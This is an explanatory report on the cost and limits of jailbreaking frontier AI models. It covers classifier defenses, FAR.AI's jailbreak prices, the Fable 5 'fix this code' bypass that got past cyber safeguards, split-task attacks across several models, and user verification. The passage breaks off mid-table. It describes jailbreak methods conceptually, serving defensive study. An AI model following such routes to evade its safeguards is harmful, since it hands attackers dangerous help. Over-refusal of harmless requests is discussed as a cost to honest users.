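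The study tested whether each defense could be broken and deliberately did not measure how hard it was. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and against the detectors they could see how confident the detector was, which customers of a commercial product usually can't. The researchers argue that a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented machines isn't secure in the sense that a good cipher is. They are right, but not everyone needs that much security. An airline that stands to lose £300 to a false refund claim can accept a defense that costs thousands of pounds to break, as long as it detects the fraud before the passenger can repeat it.

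The twelve defenses also don't cover every design. Nasr and colleagues left out agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attack would necessarily have failed in most of their scenarios. They note that such agents can do only a limited set of tasks.

Commercial models show a similar gap between single attempts and persistent ones. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 of them in *Proprietary Problems*. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2% of the time with a single message and 11% with several. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 3% and 25%. Three Amazon models were exceptions, resisting the longer attacks better than the single messages.

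### Two generations of classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a serious attempt to make models harder to jailbreak. Anthropic trained these safety classifiers on artificial examples it generated from a written list of what the model may and may not help with. For instance, the model may help with college chemistry homework, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. The classifiers' main target is the universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one of them is of little use.

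The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The title of Anthropic's 2025 paper on that version mentions "thousands of hours of red teaming", which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. Anthropic also paid outsiders who could break the system, and they found one universal jailbreak. The protection raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

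The first version also checked requests and answers separately, so it could miss an exchange that looks harmful only when both are read together. Its successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, checks them together, which cut successful attacks by more than half but increased computation by 50%. To reduce this, Anthropic split the work into two stages. A  probe that uses little computation checks every exchange using the model's internal activity, and a stronger classifier checks only those the probe flags. False alarms from the probe are tolerable because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. The whole system increases computation by about 1%. In a month of real use, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests, which still affects many people if millions use the service.

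Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

This record gives a rough idea of how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak. If red-teamers found them at random, at an average rate of one every 567 hours, the chance of finding none in 1,700 hours would be e^(−1,700/567), or 5%. So on these assumptions, we can be 95% confident that the average time is more than 567 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work. But red-teamers don't search at random. They learn from each other and can all miss the same thing, and someone with a new idea might need only a day.

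In February 2026, an automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, succeeded against the strongest classifiers that companies had deployed.

### Expert time

The Institute also records how long its own experts take to break a model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given when GPT-5 was new, Xander Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the earlier one in about 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

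Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. The times vary just as much within a single model. One took about five hours to break for the biological requests that its developer had worked hardest to block, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. So a company can truthfully report strong safeguards on the same day that people post the model's toxic output online.

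Davies attributes the improvement to targeted work by the companies, not to more intelligent models. The biological example supports him, since the model was equally intelligent in both tests. In a contest his team ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were also only slightly harder to break.

Davies's team had nevertheless jailbroken every model it tested. Each time defenders made progress, attackers developed more sophisticated methods, and he thought the problem was far from solved.

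He calls expert time a rough measure. Its obvious weakness is that only the first attacker has to spend the time to find a jailbreak. If that person publishes the jailbreak, everyone else can copy it in minutes until the developer fixes the flaw. His team got past the earlier model so quickly by copying a published one.

### FAR.AI's prices

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, priced jailbreaks for four leading commercial models. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) uses 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A jailbreak counts as universal if it gets specific, relevant and harmful answers to at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75%).

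The team built its attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

To estimate a price, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who has their software and watches the budget:

1. The attacker picks a combination at random and tries it on 8 requests. If it fails on more than half of them, the attacker drops it and picks another.
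2. If it passes, the attacker continues until it has faced 103 requests, enough to be fairly sure whether it is universal.
3. The attacker stops at the first combination that succeeds on at least 75%.

The expected cost is then roughly

price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried.

Suppose one combination in ten passes the first check. The average combination then uses 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries. If one combination in a hundred is universal and each query costs 10 cents, the attacker would expect to pay 17.5 × 100 × $0.10 = $175. The researchers raise the estimate if the successful combinations are mostly variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer independent chances of success.

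This method gave the following prices for a first universal jailbreak:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

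The better-known figures, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are average costs per universal jailbreak found. The random combinations included 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini, and the averages count near-duplicates as separate finds. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives an average of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain alone. It also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

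The $14,200 figure is a lower bound on the cost of breaking Claude or GPT, not an estimate of it, and it depends on how many attacks FAR.AI ran. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail would be 0.997^1,000, or 5%. After 1,000 failures, the researchers can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% work, and that an attacker would need to try more than 333 on average. Testing 2,000 combinations without success would have doubled the bound, even though the models were the same. Grok's price in biology is the same as Claude's because both are lower bounds set by the number of attacks tested.

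FAR.AI says the cost of breaking a model varied by more than a hundredfold. Dividing $14,200 by $58 gives 245, but that compares a lower bound with an average. In the table, which uses one method throughout, the strongest models cost at least 139 times as much to break as Grok for chemical weapons and at least 69 times as much for cyberattacks. The gap is very large in four of the five domains, but the test showed no difference in biology.

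Skilled attackers can break the weaker models in even fewer tries. Of the 500 combinations the red-teamer chose, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok in at least one domain, and 231 were for Gemini. Someone with the red-teamer's experience would need 1.3 tries on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok, compared with about 16 for someone choosing at random. None of the 500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT.

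The most important limitation is that the attacks were all fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, including the UK Institute's February attack, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. The leaderboard is therefore a very large version of the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues criticized. It is good evidence that Grok's and Gemini's safeguards were weak, but much weaker evidence that Claude's and GPT's were strong. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, is explicit that this is not the hardest possible test.

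The prices also cover only query fees, not the work of building the software or dealing with any account bans. The automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample, so the true counts are probably higher.

Nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were correct, either. Anthropic had found that some jailbreaks make a model much less competent, cutting its score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as low as 32%. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of competence disappears as models become more capable.

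A separate ranking in F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (August 2026) also put Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

### Newer models, newer tests

Fable 5 still gives harmful answers to some adaptive attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, on topics from hate speech to malware. Another AI model, running on the lab's own machines, wrote the attacks. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. For the two kinds of attack used on all three models, the success rates were 5.76% against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against the newer Fable 5, and 8.19% against its successor, Fable 5.1.

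Fixed disguises succeeded in at most 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts against each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The most successful method revised its requests in response to the model's answers, though more than half of its successes against each Fable model came at the first step.

Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 partly because it gave some answer to only 56% of the harmful prompts, while Opus 4.8 answered 91%. Among the prompts they answered, the adaptive search succeeded about 10% of the time against both models. Refusing a harmful request is a good defense, but a model that refuses very readily may also refuse harmless questions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index on December 1, scores models on both kinds of refusal.

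The higher rate for Fable 5.1 suggests that safeguards can get worse from one version to the next. But Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a different model, which may have been stronger, and doesn't trust the exact size of the difference. Fable 5.1 also resisted the adaptive search better than Fable 5 did on requests that endanger children.

These percentages are consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, because Franco measured how often an attack on a single request succeeds, across a much wider range of harms. One success is enough for someone who wants a single piece of convincing misinformation, but someone who wants to make a chemical weapon needs correct answers to a long series of questions, and a method that fails on 95% of them is of little use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed in November 2026 to grade jailbreaks accordingly, by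 the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

The newest figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which estimates the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the estimated chance for chemical weapons requests was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon.

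Other developers are much further behind. FAR.AI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, in November. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that it complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, and up to 99.4% with one short jailbreak. Direct requests alone would have made the model look extremely safe. In May, attackers with little skill had succeeded 98–100% of the time against another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026). A public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged.

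### Is security a choice?

Davies's team broke every model it tried, all twelve defenses in Nasr and colleagues' study failed, and an automated attack beat the strongest classifiers. Even so, FAR.AI said in its announcement that security today is "a choice, not a limit of technology", which is nearly the opposite of concluding that safeguards are a waste of effort because someone will always get through.

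Both sides have a point, because a model can be breakable and still be very expensive to break. Successful attacks so far fit the claim that a large enough budget will break a guarded model, but that claim means little without a figure for the budget, and developers clearly have a lot of influence over how large it must be.

The best evidence for this comes from comparisons within one company. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in chemistry cost about $100. In biology, the red-teamer found no universal jailbreak for it, although ten of the red-teamer's combinations had been universal jailbreaks for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. A company that can protect a model in one domain can presumably do so in others. The overhead of protection has also fallen, if Anthropic's 1% is typical. AI Frontiers reports that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. Gleave, who co-wrote that article, had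 been pessimistic about defenses until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

But FAR.AI's slogan overstates its evidence. Its tests show that a developer can choose to block known attacks, but not that any developer can choose to be safe from an expert who adapts. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, Fable 5 itself had returned on July 1, two weeks before the test, from a suspension over a cybersecurity jailbreak. Some developers also don't have the choice. Timm and colleagues credit the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and repair, which a new company can't have done yet. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't rely on classifiers, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. Davies reported much less progress on protecting such models.

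Whether a price is high enough to deter attackers depends on the threat model. $14,200 would put off nearly every bored teenager, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. The price may fall quickly as automated attacks replace expert labor.

An attacker whom Claude refuses can also try Grok, so safeguards that are hard to break on one model do little to prevent a harm if a model that is easier to break gives equally good help. Such safeguards matter most when the best-protected models are also the most capable, because attackers who switch to a less protected model then get worse help.

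## When a harmful request looks like ordinary use

FAR.AI's testers used requests that almost anyone would recognize as harmful. But in June 2026, a request that programmers make every day led the US government to restrict one of the most capable AI models. When attackers and honest users send the same words, a filter that checks only the words can't block the attackers without also blocking the honest users.

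### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with two levels of safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that defend important software. Fable 5 was for general use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's safeguards had to keep that ability from the public, and Anthropic knew they would also get in the way of honest work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) quotes an Anthropic product manager who called the launch settings deliberately conservative.

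On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called government officials about a report in which its researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

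Both models were still available when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived just after 5 p.m. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported that the US had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

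On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new safety classifier.

### "Fix this code"

The best public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. Anthropic had shown her the report and asked for her opinion. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote some new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several steps by hand to turn its output into scripts that test whether the patches work.

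Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a request to fix code could also help an attacker spot weaknesses in someone else's software. A test script can reveal even more, because the most direct way to test a patch is to attempt the attack it is meant to stop. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, people familiar with Amazon's concerns said they centered on "proofs of concept", programs that demonstrate a flaw. Anthropic confirms that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

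The administration had reason to worry. Fable 5's safeguards kept Mythos 5's abilities from the public, and researchers had gotten past some of those safeguards within days. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the White House was concerned that if Americans could do this, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that the government didn't see other models as comparable threats because they fell short of Mythos.

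Officials also thought Anthropic wasn't taking the problem seriously. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying Anthropic had received no details and never refused to fix anything. Nolan also relays a report from the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion with the company.

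Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. One unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, the call would look less like an attack on a business partner. Amazon sells computing to governments and companies that attackers want to break into, so it had good reason to care about the answer.

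Anthropic's main defense was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the flaws in the report, and many less capable ones found them too, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and exploiting them but "are not uniquely good at these tasks".

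This is good evidence about the flaws described in the report, even though Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it is weaker evidence about what officials feared. The researchers had used known and planted flaws, which weaker models turned out to be able to find too. The more important question is whether "fix this code" would also get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but a test on easier flaws can't settle that.

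Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that there had been a bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and in her view Fable 5 had helped with that work. She argued that nobody could meaningfully fix this behavior, and that trying would only make the model worse for defense.

Anthropic's new classifier nevertheless blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure. Moussouris was therefore wrong that the technique couldn't be blocked, but right about who would be affected. How much the block achieves is also unclear, since Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same flaws. An attacker may get much the same help from Opus 4.8 unless its own safeguards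 block the request.

### Four categories of cyber use

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. Much of the list concerns dual-use abilities, which serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
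| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
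| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analyzing logs, studying for a security certificate | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic says that every security ability is dual use to some extent. It bans some techniques that defenders regularly use because they help attackers far more. High-risk activities are everyday work for security professionals, and their legitimacy depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", neither of which a classifier can determine from the request.

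The boundary between high and low risk also changes as other models improve. Finding a particular flaw is high-risk until other widely available models can easily do it, so a competitor's new release can make the same request low-risk. This rule makes sense, since blocking help that anyone can get elsewhere mostly hurts honest users. But it is hard to apply, because the classifier has to estimate how difficult a flaw is to find, possibly before anyone has found it.

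The work in Amazon's report falls into three of the four categories. Fixing a known flaw is benign, and finding one that other models can find is low-risk. Writing code that exploits a flaw looks like exploit development, which is high-risk and should be blocked by Fable 5. Anthropic described the technique as involving only routine defensive work, but at least one output was high-risk by Anthropic's own list. Amazon seems to have found a real gap, though probably a small one.

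### What the words leave out

Suppose a hospital's security engineer and a thief each ask a model, in identical words, to find the flaws in a piece of hospital software. A filter that checks only the text has to treat them alike, so if it blocks 99% of the thieves who send that request, it also blocks 99% of the engineers who do.

A more intelligent filter wouldn't help, because it would still lack a fact about the world. The rule can be perfectly clear, such as "help only people who have the owner's permission", but even a brilliant human reader would have to guess whether the user has that permission. The theorem of Ball and colleagues describes a different problem, in which a filter fails because it has too little computing power to read a hidden message. Here the message isn't hidden.

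The developer can still decide whether answering is worthwhile on average. Let p be the share of people sending a given request who are malicious, H the harm from helping one of them, and B the benefit from helping one honest person. Answering does more good than harm if

p × H < (1 − p) × B.

If helping an attacker does 10,000 times as much harm as helping a defender does good, the developer should answer only when fewer than about one sender in 10,000 is malicious. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but the comparison explains why developers treat requests so differently. Debugging a spreadsheet can do very little harm, so the model should help everyone who asks. Malware can do great harm and little good, so the model should refuse every request for it. Requests are difficult when the potential harm and benefit are both large, because the answer then depends heavily on the share of senders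 who are malicious.

Text does provide some evidence about p. Careless attackers may say what they plan to do, and a long conversation reveals more than a single message. Amazon's technique took several steps, which presumably gave the new classifier more to recognize than three common words. But a determined attacker can remove such clues by copying the way defenders write. A filter can also prompt users for their purpose, but they can lie.

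### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Attackers may not even need to send a suspicious request, because they can divide a harmful task into parts that are harmless on their own. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this a mosaic prompt. They write a harmful result w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where each e is a permissible piece and S is the structure that joins them. One of their examples is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The functions inside such a program can be benign individually (backup software encrypts files too). A user who asks for each function in a separate conversation never shows the filter the whole program. The filter can judge every reply correctly and the user still ends up with ransomware.

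They compare this to a loophole Isaac Asimov described in his fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Several robots each carry out a step that seems innocent to them, and together the steps poison someone.

Even if a filter allows a model only two different replies, such as "yes" and "no", a user could in theory extract any forbidden text from the model one bit at a time, using a new conversation for each bit. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each, would take 24,000 conversations. This assumes that the model converts the text to bits without errors and that no filter catches the questions. The example shows that filtering replies can't guarantee that forbidden text is blocked, but it doesn't show that anyone would attack a chatbot this way.

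A more basic limitation of splitting a task, which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, is that the attacker must already know which pieces to request and how to join them. For example, a model will provide the letters that make up any harmful text, but someone who can put them in the right order already knows the text. Splitting helps an attacker only when the pieces are hard to make and easy to join. An experienced programmer who needs five functions knows how to combine them, but a novice who wants to build a weapon may not know which pieces to ask for.

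*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) examines what happens when an attacker splits a harmful task among several models. Many such tasks combine a difficult but innocent part with an easy but malicious one. A leading model can do the first part but will refuse the second. A weaker model with published weights may be unable to do the first part but will often agree to do the second.

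In the researchers' threat model, the attacker chooses a model and a prompt at each turn, sees the output, and wins by getting an output with the intended harmful property. The attacker's own abilities must be limited, since someone who could write that output alone would gain nothing from using a model. They therefore had the attacker follow a fixed, automatic strategy.

Their main experiment concerned code with a deliberate flaw, which an attacker might slip into a public software project and exploit later. They paired each of 100 programming tasks with three possible flaws, for 300 cases. The strong model wrote a secure program from a prompt that didn't mention a flaw, and the weak model then edited the flaw in. For comparison, they had each model do the whole task alone, both in one step and in two. GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw.

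| Weak model | Alone, one step | Alone, two steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 17% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 16% | 31% |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it nearly always refused. Dividing the task into two steps made almost no difference without a second model. The largest gain from combining models was from about 3% to 43%, while Mixtral improved only from 25% to 31%.

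Some tasks have no obvious harmless part. For these, the researchers had the weak model write three related but harmless tasks, had the strong model solve them, and gave the weak model the solutions as examples. On 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 11% for Mixtral alone and less than 2% for Opus alone. On one set of explicit image tasks, a pair of models succeeded 30% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than 2% of the time.

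These experiments have clear weaknesses. An AI model wrote the programming tasks and another graded the results, and the researchers did not try very hard to jailbreak the strong models, which might have worked better. The models are also several generations old. Jones and colleagues found that success generally rose when either the strong or the weak model improved, and predicted that the problem would grow. It could also shrink in some areas, because an attacker whose weak model can do the whole job does not need a strong one, though the victim would still be harmed.

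This case is worrying for a developer because the strong model did nothing wrong when it wrote secure code for someone who asked for it. This is misuse of intended capabilities, so making the model harder to jailbreak would not prevent it. It would be absurd to prevent it by having the model refuse to write secure code.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology, March 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from cases like these that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without saying where and how people will use it. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

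A request to write a phishing email can look like ordinary use. In phishing, a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are attached. Only the attachment is malicious, and the model that wrote the email never saw it. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Homework is a more innocent example, since a model can't tell whether an essay question comes from a curious adult or from a student who should be answering it alone.

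They conclude that defenses against misuse should mostly be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous links work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review an account's past activity. This is easier than judging a single request, because the account may have sent hundreds of requests and investigators may by then have found an actual attack to compare them with.

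Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first listed intimate images of adults made without consent too, but changed their minds after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, because refusing to make them reduces a model's usefulness much less than refusing to write emails would. A model-level rule can therefore be worthwhile even when the model lacks the context to apply it accurately, if the honest users it blocks don't lose much.

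Cullen O'Keefe (2024) made a similar objection in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that finding the best place takes case-by-case judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that training models to refuse is useless, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. But "not a model property" is a much stronger slogan than "often not a model property", and their own exceptions support only the weaker version.

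A second objection is that models differ in what they can do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it, and in 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in automated flaw-finding. Two years later, Anthropic was selling a model that it rated above nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. The same request, made by the same person for the same purpose, can be harmless with an old model and dangerous with a new one, so risk depends on the model as well as the context. Anthropic applies a test of marginal risk to the model's answers when it separates high-risk from low-risk flaw-finding.

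Outside defenses have limits too. Email scanners have had a couple of decades to improve, but a hospital that can't update an old machine has no equivalent protection against a newly discovered flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that such defenses place a large burden on the rest of society. Their central point still holds, though. The text of a request like "fix this code" doesn't contain the missing information, so the developer has to get it elsewhere or do without it.

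### Checking who is asking

A developer can check who its users are and relax its safeguards for those who pass, while keeping them strict for everyone else. This lowers p in the earlier formula for the people who pass. Suppose one in 1,000 people who want a certain kind of exploit is malicious, which is ten times too many to justify answering. If the check stops 99% of the malicious people and lets all the honest ones through, about one in 100,000 of those who pass is malicious, and answering them becomes worthwhile.

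OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* described such a program in May 2026, a month before the Fable 5 episode. It has three levels: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialized work such as penetration testing. In OpenAI's examples, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit for a published flaw and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected software. A verified defender who made the same request got the exploit. When the user asked to try it on a live system, the verified defender's version refused and GPT-5.5-Cyber complied. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5-Cyber isn't meant to be significantly more capable, only more permissive, so the different answers mainly reflect how much OpenAI trusts the user.

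Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were a simpler version of the same idea, with a small group of chosen partners on one side and the public on the other. In October, Anthropic expanded its own verification program to three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

- Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie.
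- Red Team Access covers penetration testing and writing exploits. Only organizations can apply, and they need evidence of real security work. A small testing firm, for example, needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of a recent job.
- Specialized Access covers tests on critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth together with the US government.

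Some uses remain off limits in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

These checks can establish that an applicant is a particular person, that a company exists, and that its staff have done this kind of work before, but not what someone will do next. A certified tester may be in debt or angry with a former employer. An identity check also doesn't show that a particular job is authorized. In-house teams that apply for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this is still the applicant's word. OpenAI says that broader access will require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission, and a passport helps only with the first.

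Perhaps the main benefit of verification is that it makes users accountable. Someone who has handed over a passport has more to lose than someone with a throwaway email address, and Anthropic generally requires program members to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. This should deter a professional with a career to protect, but will be much less effective against a spy working under a government's protection.

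Someone else may be using an honest member's account. Anyone who steals a verified account gains its privileges, so verification makes some accounts more valuable to steal. Both companies therefore ask for sign-in methods that resist phishing, at least for higher levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company also considers whether someone could divert an applicant's access or force the applicant to hand it over, and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Restricting a model to selected organizations isn't foolproof either. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorized access to Mythos Preview, the earlier model that Anthropic had restricted in this way.

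Verification also shuts out some people who would do good work. A gifted teenager who finds flaws for fun can't show a company registration, and an independent researcher can't get Red Team Access no matter how skilled she is. The easiest fact to verify may also not be the one that matters. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality in June, it could have kept serving Americans, but many of the defenders who relied on Fable 5 were foreign, and an American user could still be a criminal.

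Anthropic has also tried controlling the model's output instead of who uses it. In August it began letting business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, and can't tell the model to write an exploit. This removes the most dangerous outputs without requiring Anthropic to guess the user's intentions. But a list of flaws is still useful to an attacker if the code belongs to someone else. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns. Having a copy of private code is at least some evidence of a right to it, but this doesn't hold for open-source code, which anyone can download.

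These checks do little to stop split tasks. Developers verify people who ask for something dangerous, but an attacker who uses a strong model only for the harmless part of a task never asks it for anything dangerous. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the strong model wrote ordinary, secure programs, and no developer checks users' identities before helping with those.

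## How people game algorithms without breaking them

Someone who splits up a harmful task still wants something harmful, but most people who try to outwit an algorithm want a loan, a university place or a higher search ranking. They get it by gaming the system within its rules. Mathematicians have found some rules that nobody can profitably game. Most rules that score people or web pages aren't of this kind, and making them harder to game usually leaves honest people worse off in some way.

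### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a university might use the number of books at home to predict which applicants will succeed. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) point out in *Strategic Classification* that, because books are cheap, parents who heard about this would fill their attics with books that nobody reads. The university could still count the books, but the count would no longer predict much about how well applicants would do.

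This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed something similar in monetary policy in the 1970s. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made much the same point about social statistics, and added that aiming at a statistic also distorts whatever it was supposed to monitor. In the example, families would buy books they don't read with money they could have spent on a tutor.

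Neither law holds for every measure. A measure is harder to game when it is hard to improve without improving the thing it measures. The book count fails because buying books is much easier than becoming a family that reads them. A driving test works better, since the easiest way to pass it is usually to learn to drive.

### Votes, auctions and thermostats

Suppose the nine members of a book club each rank three authors. The author with the fewest first places drops out, and those votes pass to the voters' next choices. The members' true preferences are:

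| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
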